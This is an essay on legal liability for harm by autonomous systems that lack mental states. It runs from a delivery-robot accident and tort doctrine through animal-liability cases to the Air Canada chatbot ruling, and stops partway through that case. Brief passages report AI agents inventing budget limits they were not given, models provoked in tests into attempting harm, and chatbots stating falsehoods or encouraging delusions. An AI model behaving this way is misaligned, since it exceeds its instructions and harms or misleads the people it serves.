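# Legal liability for harm caused by autonomous systems that lack mental states

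## How liability rules use a person's state of mind

Legal liability for autonomous systems concerns who must pay or face punishment when a machine or program causes harm through an action that no human chose. These systems, which can include delivery robots, driverless cars, chatbots and software agents, pick some of their own actions without a person approving each one. Many legal rules depend on what the person who did the harm knew, wanted or should have expected, and with an autonomous system there may be no such person. Some liability rules don't depend on anyone's state of mind and apply to machines with little change. A claim under a rule that requires proof of intent or knowledge can fail because the system has no mental states.

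An accident in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates most of these rules. On September 22, 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, waited for a Starship Technologies food delivery robot to pass her on the sidewalk and then walked behind it. The robot abruptly reversed and knocked her down. It moved forward a few feet, reversed toward her again while she lay on the ground, and stopped before hitting her again. Van Buhler (2023), a campus police officer, watched the security footage, saw no car or other obstacle in front of the robot when it first reversed, and headed the police report "Information Report, No Crime".

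Perez has since sued Starship and an unidentified remote operator, alleging negligence and strict product liability, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture. Her claim is in tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for compensation.

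If a person had shoved Perez to the ground, her lawyers would have to prove intent to win on an intentional tort. They would have to show that the person wanted to hit her or, under the Restatement (Second) of Torts (a summary of American case law that courts often follow), knew that the blow was substantially certain. Recklessness requires less, only that the person was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Both tests depend on what the person was thinking. Criminal lawyers call the mental part of an offense *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, ranks four grades of it: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The footage in Tempe showed a machine hitting a woman and no human whose purpose or awareness a prosecutor could try to prove. But Perez's lawyers allege that the remote operator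 either failed to step in or steered the robot backward into her path. If the operator steered it, what he or she saw and meant would matter.

Negligence is an odd item on the Code's list because it is hardly a state of mind. People are negligent when they take less care than a reasonable person would have taken, whatever they were thinking. Lawyers call this an objective standard. Much of the comparison depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected that general kind of harm. Pedestrians walk behind slow robots on sidewalks, so it is easy to foresee that a robot could hit someone while reversing. The argument in a case like this one would be about sensors, testing and monitoring.

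Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care. In product cases the claimant must still show a defect, which can be a manufacturing defect in one unit, a design defect in the whole line, or a missing or inadequate warning. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This brings "strict" liability for design quite close to negligence, though the court judges the product instead of the people who made it. Perez's lawyers call the robot's software and sensors defective and unreasonably dangerous, and that claim could succeed even if every engineer at Starship had good intentions.

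Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, liable for a wrong that someone else committed. If the remote operator was careless on the job, Starship would owe damages no matter how careful its managers were. Courts do not examine the employer's state of mind, but they may have to examine the employee's, because the employee must have committed a wrong and some wrongs require intent. Arizona's rules make this kind of liability easier to establish. According to FOX 10 Phoenix, a company that runs delivery robots there must have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control of it. A court can therefore examine that agent's care even when the robot chose the movement.

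### What it means to lack mental states

The phrase "lacks mental states" refers here to legal status. Courts do not treat any AI system as a person who can hold an intention or be sued. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems are legal objects, without rights or duties, wherever the law has ruled on the matter. Cars and pet dogs are also legal objects. When an object causes harm, lawyers trace responsibility to a person, for instance through product liability or an owner's liability for an animal. If they cannot trace it to anyone, the event is an "act of god" and the victim bears the loss.

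This classification does not depend on whether any AI system is conscious or has what a philosopher would call beliefs and desires.

There is disagreement about how often nobody can be held liable. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official law reform body for England and Wales, attributes many of the legal problems with AI partly to its lack of legal personality. The Commission warns of "liability gaps", cases where "no natural or legal person is liable", meaning neither a human nor a company. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes this definition. In one of the Commission's examples, described in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, a company lets an AI system send messages to investors without anyone checking them first. Some of the messages are false, but no employee knew that,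 so an offense that requires knowledge is hard to prove against anyone.

Other English lawyers are less concerned. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement by a group of barristers and academics. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concludes that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Taskforce considered only private law and "non-deliberate" harms, where negligence and product liability often apply and nobody's intentions need to be proved. The investor example involves a crime that requires knowledge, and the gap in the law is widest where a rule requires a guilty mind.

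### Two remedies from Ayres and Balkin

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving the job to a program. They offer two remedies, both based on techniques that courts already use on people and corporations.

The first approach is to ascribe an intention to the program. A court would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and would hold the humans behind it responsible for the result. The second approach is to stop asking about intention and hold those humans to an objective standard. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to exercise reasonable care. Where the law already sets a stricter standard,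 that standard would still apply. For example, a firm that uses a program to manage clients' money would owe them the same high duty of loyalty and care that a human adviser owes.

Ayres and Balkin identify three ways a human can become liable: by having the program act on their behalf, as an employer does with an employee; by training, designing or supervising it carelessly; and by offering it to others when a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. They apply the second to copyright. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for "willful" infringement, but a language model cannot be willful. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether its developer took reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as adding filters that block long passages of training material, and would make those steps a condition of the fair use defense. They treat false and damaging statements by chatbots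 similarly, as a problem of careless design.

Ayres and Balkin begin with why guilty-mind rules exist. Such rules let some harmful conduct go unpunished, and they think the best reason for accepting this is human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the defendant had some subjective understanding of their threatening character. Justice Elena Kagan explained that speakers who fear a mistaken verdict, or just the expense of a case, will censor lawful speech as well. A program has no political liberty, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence it. Ayres and Balkin therefore argue that the reason for the protection is absent and nothing outweighs the harm to victims.

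Ayres and Balkin anticipate the objection that people have a right to hear what programs produce. They answer that an audience's wish to listen does not protect a human speaker who knowingly defames a public figure. That is a fair answer, but a harder objection is that developers, unlike programs, fear lawsuits and can train a program to refuse lawful and useful requests along with harmful ones, so liability may still chill the program's output. Ayres and Balkin would limit this effect by requiring reasonable precautions rather than perfect ones. How well that works depends largely on how predictably courts decide what is reasonable.

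The first remedy goes further than the Restatement passage that Ayres and Balkin cite. Under that passage, people intend a result if they *know* that it is certain or substantially certain. Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers results that are merely foreseeable. A collision is a foreseeable consequence of reversing on a busy sidewalk, so a court that applied the presumption literally in Tempe would treat an accident as an intentional blow. They recommend ascribing intention only "where necessary", and it is hard to see why it would be necessary in an ordinary injury case, where negligence is available.

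### Treating a system's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think Ayres and Balkin give up on intention too early. They argue that legal intent has never been a description of anyone's actual mental state. In the 1954 Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man said he had been joking when he signed a paper selling his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing an employee's mental state to them or by combining what several employees knew. On this view, intent is a tool for deciding which promises bind, who deserves blame and when heavier duties apply. A judge can then ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional serves one of those purposes in the case at hand.

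Much rests on separating status from attribution. Status is whether something is a person, with rights and the capacity to sue and be sued. Attribution is whether its conduct counts as intentional, and whose conduct it counts as. Gervais and Nay leave the status of AI systems where it is and propose five factors for attribution:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps to a goal when obstacles arise
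- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how opaque its workings are
- how risky the setting is, with medicine, finance and contact with children as leading examples

The same system might meet the test for a tort and fail it for a crime.

They ran experiments on the first two factors. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system despite induced failures (missing software, denied permissions and corrupted files). The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted an easier task. It succeeded most often when all the failures occurred together, because it then abandoned the broken tools and tried something new. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software license, pairs of agents always reached a deal. They also invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. Courts often infer purpose from that sort of behavior in people.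 However, these results are weak support for a legal doctrine, because the tasks were narrow and a coding agent, Claude Code, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human direction.

Of these factors, persistence is evidence of purpose in the ordinary sense, but opacity is only a reason to spare victims from having to prove what nobody can reconstruct. Gervais and Nay can accept this because they treat intent as a tool, but "intentional" then means something close to "conduct for which somebody ought to answer". Intentional torts bring wider liability, fewer defenses and sometimes punitive damages, so a deployer (whoever puts the system to work for customers, staff or the public) has reason to contest the label even if it would owe compensation anyway.

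Gervais and Nay argue that a system's conduct can count as intentional without making the system a person in all but name. Personhood comes as a bundle, whereas attribution applies to one doctrine at a time, carries no rights, and always leaves a human or a company to pay. They reject personhood because nobody can shame or deter a program, and because any fine would ultimately fall on its developer or deployer. For the same reason, they do not ascribe a guilty mind to the system in criminal law. They look instead at the state of mind of the people who released it, at the time they decided to deploy it. Someone who puts a system into a dangerous setting without safeguards, knowing that nobody fully controls how it pursues its goals, may be reckless even if the particular harm came as a surprise.

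In practice, the same defendant would often be liable under both proposals. They differ on whether the system's behavior can itself satisfy a rule that requires intention. With their first remedy, Ayres and Balkin already partly accept that it can.

### Negligence and strict liability compared

Neither negligence nor strict liability requires a guilty mind, but they affect people's behavior differently. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) point out in *Liability for robots I* that the threat of liability has no effect on a robot, because it has no money or freedom to lose. A liability rule can therefore prevent accidents only by influencing the people who build, run or encounter the machine.

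In an invented example, a fleet of delivery robots is worth 60 to its operator. Without special care, it will cause expected harm of 100, which is the size of the possible injuries multiplied by their probability. Care costs 40 and reduces the expected harm by 70, to 30. Because care costs less than the harm it prevents, an operator who skips it is negligent. The table shows the operator's net gain under three rules, and the net gain to everyone, including victims.

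| What the operator does | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the fleet without care | 60 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Runs the fleet with care | 20 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Does not run the fleet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no liability, the operator takes no care and gains 60, while society as a whole, including the operator, loses 40. Under a negligence rule, the operator spends 40 on care, owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and gains 20. But the victims bear the remaining 30 in harm, so society is 10 worse off than if the robots were not used. Under strict liability, the operator would also have to pay that 30 and would lose 10, so it stops using the robots.

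The two rules sometimes produce the same conduct. Under negligence, a careful operator runs the fleet if it is worth more than 40, the cost of care. Under strict liability, the operator runs it only if it is worth more than 70, the cost of care plus the remaining harm. A fleet worth 80 would run with the same precautions under either rule, and only who pays for the injuries would differ. If the fleet is worth between 40 and 70, negligence allows it to run even though its total cost, including the remaining harm, exceeds its value, because a court that finds the operator careful seldom asks whether the activity should have taken place.

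With autonomous systems, the remaining harm may be large. Guerra and colleagues describe "design limitations", where a machine meets a situation nobody planned for, such as a self-driving car on an unusually slippery stretch of road. Conventional product liability would not treat the missing information about that situation as a design flaw. Strict liability of the kind in the table would still make the operator pay for the accident, giving it a reason to fund research or updates that no court would have thought to demand. American courts already impose strict liability for activities they class as abnormally dangerous.

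The example leaves out benefits to other people. If the fleet were also worth 15 to the neighborhood, perhaps because it took vans off the road, running it with care would leave society 5 ahead, but strict liability would still stop it. Guerra and colleagues expect machine error to do far less harm to society than human negligence, and so expect that replacing people with machines would by itself reduce accidents. If they are right, applying strict liability only to machines could keep more dangerous human drivers at work, because human drivers are usually liable only for negligence.

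This analysis also leaves out the victim's own care. Suppose pedestrians could cut the remaining harm from 30 to 10 by taking precautions that cost them 5. Running the fleet with care would then leave everyone together 5 better off. Under negligence, pedestrians bear that harm and so have a financial reason to watch out. Full compensation under strict liability removes that reason, though people still want to avoid being injured. Courts deal with this by apportionment, dividing fault and payment among the parties, including the victim.

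Finally, the table assumes that the operator can pay. Under strict liability, an operator that could pay only half of any award would keep 10 by running the fleet without care and only 5 by running it with care. It would therefore drop the care, and everyone together would lose 40. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof", and compulsory insurance is a common remedy. An attorney discussing the Tempe accident told KYMA that Arizona requires at least $100,000 of insurance on each delivery robot.

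## A dog bite in New York and the scienter rule for dangerous animals

Long before robots existed, courts had to decide who pays when an animal, which cannot have a guilty mind, causes harm. A dog cannot commit a tort, so courts ask whether its keeper is liable. Under the traditional rule for pets and livestock, a keeper who knew that an animal was dangerous is strictly liable, and must pay for the harm it does however carefully they looked after it. But a keeper who did not know of the danger may owe nothing. Lawyers call knowledge of the danger *scienter*, from the Latin for "knowingly".

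In *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reconsidered the scienter rule after a dog bit a mail carrier. On December 8, 2018, Rebecca Flanders drove up to the house of Stephen and Michelle Goodfellow with a package and found their mailbox missing. She heard a dog barking, but neither the post office nor her scanner had warned her about a dangerous dog, and she saw no warning sign on the property. She waited until she was sure the dog was indoors and then went to the porch. When Stephen Goodfellow opened the door, the dog, which weighed about 70 pounds, slipped past him and lunged toward her neck. She raised her hand, and it bit her shoulder and held on until he broke its grip. The bite tore a muscle and left permanent scars, and Flanders needed several operations.

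She sued in both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability required her to show that the Goodfellows knew or should have known of the dog's "vicious propensities". In New York, that phrase covers any tendency to behave in a way that puts people at risk, even if the behavior is friendly. Stephen said that the dog had never growled or shown its teeth in front of him, and that nobody had complained about it. Michelle said that it jumped up on people it knew out of affection, and that it didn't meet strangers because none came into the house. It had once dragged her to the ground on its leash, and it had fought with another dog during a two-week stay with a trainer.

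Two other postal workers, who had delivered to the house for several years, described the dog differently. One swore the dog bit at the window as he approached, spraying it with saliva, and slammed into the glass as if to get through. He called it the most aggressive dog he had met on his routes. The other said it made so much noise that anyone at home would have known. He had not reported it, because the horseshoe driveway let him leave quickly.

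The trial court dismissed the case without a trial, and an intermediate appeals court agreed. Nothing proved that the Goodfellows had been at home during these episodes or had heard about them. On April 17, 2025, the Court of Appeals unanimously reversed. The judges reasoned that a jury might not believe the owners were unaware of such behavior in their own house, and might conclude that they should have known about it. The court restored the strict liability claim and sent the case back without deciding whether the Goodfellows must pay.

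### Why the court allowed negligence claims

Flanders's negligence claim faced a different obstacle, the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006). Larry Bard, a carpenter, was repairing the cows' mattresses in a dairy barn when a bull charged him and slammed him into the pipes of a stall, breaking ribs and lacerating his liver. Nobody had told him that a bull roamed that part of the barn.

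Fred had never threatened anyone, so Bard could not win under the scienter rule. He argued instead that breeding bulls are generally dangerous, which an animal scientist confirmed, and that a careful farmer would have restrained Fred or warned visitors. Four of the seven judges rejected this argument. In their view, Bard was claiming that the farmer should have known Fred was dangerous just because he was a bull, and New York had never accepted that kind of proof. They held that the owner of a domestic animal could be liable only under the scienter rule.

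Judge R.S. Smith, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that either of the carpenters on the job could easily have put up a partition if someone had mentioned the bull. He saw no good reason to hold people liable for harm from carelessness with a car but not with a bull. He also predicted that exceptions would erode the rule, and they did. In 2013 the court allowed a negligence claim by a driver who had hit a stray cow, though in 2015 it refused to extend that exception to dogs. In 2017 a lower court reluctantly rejected a claim by someone struck by a metal bicycle rack that a dog had dragged into a busy city street. In 2020 the higher court allowed negligence claims against veterinary clinics.

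In Flanders's appeal, the New York Court of Appeals overruled *Bard* on this point because it had come to regard the rule as unpredictable and sometimes unjust. New York was also an outlier. About 36 states expressly recognized negligence claims for injuries by animals as of 2015, and the court found no sign that the number had changed. An injured person in New York can now claim strict liability if the owner knew or should have known of the danger, negligence if the owner took too little care, or both.

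The court's reasoning about incentives is the part most relevant to other kinds of risk. The court observed that if owners pay only when they know their animal is dangerous, they have "little reason to familiarize themselves" with what might make it dangerous, and so little reason to guard against the danger.

Suppose an animal or a machine has a one in ten chance of having a hidden fault that would cause harm of 50. A test that reveals the fault costs 2, and curing it costs 20. Testing lowers the expected cost to society from 5 (a tenth of 50) to 4 (2 plus a tenth of 20). But if owners are liable only for dangers they actually know about, an owner who skips the test pays nothing, while one who runs it expects to pay 4. Under negligence, a court can treat the failure to test as carelessness. An owner who skips the test then expects to pay 5, so testing is cheaper.

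Most versions of the scienter rule also cover some dangers that the owner did not actually know about, and how many depends on the wording. New York's test covers what the owner "should have known". The Restatements use "reason to know", which the Restatement (Second) defines as having information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. An owner with no such information has no duty to look for it. According to the postal workers, the Goodfellows' dog behaved loudly enough to give its owners this information without any investigation, but a fault that appears only when somebody pays for a test gives an owner no such information until the test is done.

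### Wild and domestic animals

The modern scienter rule goes back to *May v. Burdett*, an English case of 1846. A monkey bit Sophia May, and she and her husband sued its owner, alleging that he knew it was in the habit of biting people. The owner argued that their claim was incomplete because they had not alleged that he was careless in keeping it. The court held that keeping such an animal with knowledge of its habits was the wrong, so the Mays did not have to allege carelessness.

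Later judges divided animals into two classes. In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), Mr Justice Brett explained that the owner of a tiger or another naturally fierce animal is liable without evidence of scienter. If the animal belongs to a class that is not usually ferocious, the victim must show that the owner had notice of its tendency to bite.

American law keeps this division. Lewis & Clark Law School's course handout *Strict Liability* reproduces the current wording from the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Under section 22, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes, regardless of what the owner knew. An animal counts as wild if people have not generally domesticated its category and such animals are likely to injure someone unless restrained.

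Section 23 covers individual animals that are dangerous but belong to other categories. The claimant must prove that the animal had dangerous tendencies "abnormal for the animal's category" and that the owner or possessor knew or had reason to know of them. The harm must also result from those tendencies, so section 23 does not apply if a visitor trips over a sleeping dog that is known to bite. Under section 25, a court reduces the award if the victim was careless.

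A wild animal's good behavior does not protect its keeper from liability. In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), decided by the Queen's Bench Division, a small dog upset a tame Burmese elephant, which knocked down a fairground booth and injured a performer. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay damages because the law classes elephants as wild animals.

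*The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) examines the Restatement's reasons for applying different rules to tigers and dogs, several of which also support strict liability for blasting. One reason is reciprocity. Many households own dogs and cats, so they impose modest risks on one another, whereas someone who keeps a tiger imposes an unusual risk on neighbors who impose nothing similar in return. Another reason, which the delivery-robot fleet illustrated, is that strict liability makes owners consider the likely injuries when they decide whether to keep a tiger at all.

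Simons thinks these reasons would justify wider strict liability than the Restatement accepts. A dog's companionship benefits its owner but not a passing stranger, which seems like a reason to hold the owner strictly liable for a first bite too. About half of American jurisdictions do so by statute.

The Restatement also limits who can use the strict liability rules. People who approach an animal to get some benefit from it must prove negligence. If a lion escapes from a zoo and injures someone who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but a paying visitor injured by the lion must prove that the zoo was negligent. Veterinarians and dog groomers must also prove negligence.

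### Dangers that a whole class shares

Farmers know that bulls and rams are more dangerous than cows and ewes. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), the Washington Court of Appeals considered whether that general knowledge can take the place of knowledge about one animal. Jay Rhodes, who was 82, let his friend Rodney MacHugh keep sheep on his land. MacHugh had bred sheep for over thirty years and had just bought a young ram, choosing it as the friendliest of three that the seller had bottle-raised. Rhodes used to pet it. On August 20, 2012, after MacHugh had put several ewes in the pasture, the ram butted Rhodes from behind and kept attacking him for as long as half an hour. Rhodes had a concussion, five broken ribs, and a broken sternum and shoulder.

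Rhodes refused to accuse his friend of negligence. He asked the court to make owners strictly liable for all rams. He had some support from a comment in the Restatement (Third), which suggests that courts might someday impose strict liability for an unusually dangerous sex or breed "without individualized scienter".

The court declined, reasoning that a ram's aggression is normal for rams and so cannot be an abnormal danger, and that the temperament that makes male animals risky is linked to their usefulness for breeding. Farmers know about the danger and must take more care with a ram than with a ewe. Anyone injured because a farmer failed to take that care can sue in negligence. Rhodes lost only because he chose not to do so. Bard, whom a bull injured in New York, had tried to sue in negligence, but the court there did not allow the claim.

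English law gives a different answer. The Animals Act 1971 replaced the common law rules with two categories. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and if its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or if any damage they cause is likely to be severe. Under section 2(1), the keeper of such an animal pays for the damage it causes, whatever the keeper knew, unless a defense applies, such as the victim's own fault. For every other species, the claimant must meet three conditions in section 2(2):

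- the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it
- this likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances"
- the keeper knew of those characteristics

The word "except" led to years of legal dispute. One night in August 1996, something frightened three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley in Devon. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a busy main road, where one of them crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. A judge found that the Henleys had fenced the field properly, so the negligence claim failed. The strict liability claim went up to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, as *Mirvahedy v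 Henley* (2003).

Badly frightened horses normally bolt, so the Henleys' lawyers could argue that these horses had done nothing abnormal, and that strict liability should apply only when an animal behaves oddly even for the circumstances. On the rival reading, horses do not normally bolt *except* when something terrifies them, so bolting fits the second condition. *Bodey v Hall* (2011), a later case about the same words, traces the two readings to conflicting decisions in the Court of Appeal. The House of Lords chose the rival reading by three votes to two, so the Henleys had to pay even though they had been careful.

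The ruling does not cover every danger a species presents. Lord Nicholls gave the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury may be severe, but it comes from the cow's size and weight, which all cows have all the time, so the keeper might not be strictly liable.

The knowledge condition was easy to meet in *Mirvahedy* because the Henleys only needed to know how horses behave when they panic, not anything unusual about their own horse. General knowledge of this kind did not help Bard in New York or Rhodes in Washington. Lord Nicholls thought there were fair arguments on both sides, since people who choose to keep horses know the risks, but the ordinary risks of common animals are also part of "the normal give and take of life". He left the choice to Parliament. According to *Liability for Animals* (Mulheron, 2016), the government consulted on changing the Act in 2009 and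 two bills were proposed, but none of these efforts changed it.

### The "First Byte Rule"

In *The First Byte Rule*, Nichols (2023) argues that the liability rules for animals, and dogs in particular, should also apply to AI because both are non-human intelligences that help people and sometimes hurt them. The title puns on the "one free bite" that a dog's owner is said to get before strict liability begins. Nichols expects the rule to let businesses foresee what they might owe and to give courts established precedent.

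The analogy would also avoid the dispute between Ayres and Balkin, on one side, and Gervais and Nay, on the other, over ascribing intentions to machines. A court doesn't need to decide what a dog intended, because only the keeper's state of mind matters.

The precedents are less settled than Nichols suggests. New York changed its rule two years after the article appeared, England's highest court split three to two in a case about a frightened horse, and much of the United States has replaced the common law on dog bites with statutes. If a court treated chatbots like dogs, what a business owed would depend on which state's dog law the court followed.

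It would also have to identify the keeper. This is simple for a delivery robot like the one in Tempe, which one company owns and runs. A customer service chatbot may involve a developer that trained the model and runs it on its servers, a deployer that put it on a website, and a user who typed the question. The Restatement makes the "owner or possessor" liable, and the English Act covers anyone who owns or possesses the animal, so several people can be keepers at once. A court could treat both the developer and the deployer as keepers and divide the damages between them.

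A breeder who sells a puppy stops being its keeper. By the same reasoning, a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download would not be liable, and whoever runs the copy would be. That is an odd result for a rule that depends on knowledge, because the developer usually knows far more about the model's faults than a small business that downloaded it.

In *Whodunit?*, Pearson (2026) worries about users, such as a hypothetical grandparent who faces defamation suits after repeating on a blog a scandalous falsehood that an AI tool made up. He considers the animal rules inadequate for technology this complex and changeable, and proposes a "negligence shield", under which users would be liable only for intentional or reckless misuse. Pearson finds a precedent in *United States v. Cohen*, where a judge did not sanction a lawyer who had filed court cases invented by Google's Bard chatbot,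 because the lawyer believed in good faith that they were real. But *Cohen* concerned whether to punish a lawyer, and good faith counts for more in that decision than in a claim for compensation. A shield would also remove a reason to take easy precautions, such as spending a few minutes looking up a case before citing it.

### Which species, and what counts as a bite

Under Section 23, a court compares an animal with its category, so the outcome for an AI system depends on how the court defines the category. Chatbots sometimes confidently state falsehoods. If the category is "chatbots", this is normal, like aggression in a ram, and strict liability does not apply, but it looks abnormal if the category is "software that answers questions". Under the narrower category, courts would treat the most widespread faults most leniently, which is hard to defend when every developer can work on fixing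 them.

The English approach would cover some faults that the American one does not. Suppose that most chatbots behave well in short conversations but tend to encourage a user's delusions after many hours. Under the reading adopted in *Mirvahedy*, a keeper who knew of this tendency could be strictly liable even if every rival product shared it, because the tendency appears only in particular circumstances. A tendency to make mistakes at all times would be more like a cow's weight, which does not lead to strict liability because cows are normally heavy at all times.

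A court might also treat some AI systems like wild animals. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), a journal article on the horse case, suggests that strict liability seems fair when keepers can control a risk much better than potential victims can, as with exotic creatures that the public knows little about. A new kind of autonomous system fits that description rather well. But custom can move an animal from one class to the other. In *McQuaker v. Goddard*, an English case from 1940, the victim of a camel bite argued that a camel is a wild animal, at least in England. The court disagreed, because people have domesticated camels wherever they are found. Chatbots might escape the wild class for a similar reason, since they are already in everyday use. The wild-animal rule also applies only to classes of animals that are likely to injure people unless restrained. A large robot or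 a driverless truck fits that description better than a program that drafts emails.

If AI systems are more like dogs, the next question is what puts the keeper on notice. *Flanders* is helpful because New York does not require an earlier bite. Growling, snapping or baring teeth can be enough. When a developer's testers provoke a model into attempting something harmful in a simulation, nobody gets hurt, but the attempt resembles a dog throwing itself at a window, and it is reasonable to treat it as notice. What OpenAI already knew about its models' conduct is similarly relevant to the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

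Incident reports are more varied. A complaint that reaches the company clearly gives it knowledge of the alleged behavior. A post on an obscure forum is more like the experience of the postal workers, who never told the Goodfellows, so the question in that case was whether the owners would have noticed the behavior themselves. A company that runs a model on its own servers and keeps logs is something like an owner who is always at home, but nobody can read millions of conversations, so a court would have to decide how much monitoring to expect.

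The earlier behavior must also match the harm. A chatbot that gave a wrong drug dose in a test has shown a tendency to give bad medical advice, but not a tendency to help a user plan a burglary. If a court describes the tendency broadly enough, as "producing harmful output", any failure gives notice of every other failure, and the developer of any tested system becomes strictly liable for nearly any harm the system causes. A narrow description would instead give the developer a new free bite with each new prompt. The problem is smaller for dogs because they have only a few ways of hurting people.

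In New York, the way an owner restrained a dog can be evidence that the owner knew it was dangerous. The court in *Flanders* noted that Michelle Goodfellow had not explained whether strangers stayed out of the house because of worries about the dog. A developer's filters and published safety tests would likewise help to prove scienter. The company that investigated most would face strict liability for the dangers it found but could not fully fix, while a rival that ran no tests could plead ignorance. A negligence claim against the rival reduces this advantage, which is a good reason to adopt the scienter rule for AI only together with negligence, as New York now does for dogs.

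### Copies, updates and design

When a dog bites someone, the bite is evidence about that dog. Copies of an AI model share the same learned parameters, so a failure in one is evidence about all of them. It would be absurd for a court to treat each copy as a separate animal and give the developer a free bite for every customer. If a developer receives reports from everywhere, its knowledge of one copy should count as knowledge of all, at least where they run under similar conditions. A deployer usually sees less. A hotel that uses a chatbot may not know what the same model did at a bank, and the two copies may have different instructions and tools. A deployer should be treated as having notice of failures elsewhere only if someone told it about them or they were widely reported.

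This goes further than American animal law. In *Bard*, the New York court refused to infer anything about an individual bull from the nature of bulls. That made some sense because bulls vary and Fred, the bull in the case, had been peaceful for months, but it makes little sense for autonomous systems that are exact copies of each other.

Updates create the opposite difficulty, since the system that caused the harm may differ from the version that showed the warning signs. A developer could argue that retraining produced, in effect, a new animal with no history of harm. The Goodfellows had also sent their dog to a trainer, but two weeks of lessons would not have erased anything they already knew about it. It seems fair to presume that a known fault survives an update unless the developer has tested for it and found it gone. An update can also introduce a new fault in a system that a deployer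 has used safely for a year. The deployer did not choose the change and may not know about it, so the deployer would lack scienter and the victim would have to seek damages from the developer.

The most important difference between developers and dog owners is that developers make their systems. A dog's owner can train it, fence it in or give it away, but cannot rebuild it. Developers choose the training data, decide which behavior to reward and can correct every copy they still control. A test based only on what developers knew leaves out most of what they could have done. Product liability and negligence both allow a court to examine those choices. A system's first failure can also do much more harm than a dog's first bite, because when the same fault is running in thousands of places, many people may be hurt before the first report arrives.

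These differences count against making scienter the only test, as *Bard* did, but the rule would still be useful as an addition to negligence. A company that knew its robots sometimes reversed into pedestrians, and kept them on the sidewalk anyway, would have to pay for the next injury even if it could show that it had taken every reasonable precaution. A victim in a case like Trudy Perez's would not have to argue about sensors. The rule would help fewer chatbot users, because people who seek out a system for their own benefit are like the zoo visitor, and under the Restatement they would have to prove negligence.

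The animal rules also leave out much of the harm software can do. Sections 22 and 23 apply to physical harm, and a chatbot is more likely to cause financial loss or damage someone's reputation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes developing negligence law to fill part of this gap. Courts would allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles a person's serious wrongdoing. They would also borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a victim rely on the nature of a failure without identifying the exact flaw that caused it. The legal scholar Anat Lior prefers to compare an AI system to an employee, whose employer can be liable for a false statement that costs a customer money.

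## The Air Canada chatbot and vicarious liability

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offers reduced "bereavement" fares to people traveling because of a death in their immediate family, and Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about them. According to the reply, a customer who had already traveled could claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply also linked to a page about bereavement travel with the opposite rule, that the airline does not reduce a fare after the trip.

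Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and a return ticket five days later. An employee had told them on the phone that a bereavement fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

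Moffatt, who had no lawyer, then filed a small claim in British Columbia. The ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is only nine pages long. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly making a false statement. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
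- it made the statement negligently
- they reasonably relied on the statement
- relying on it caused them a loss

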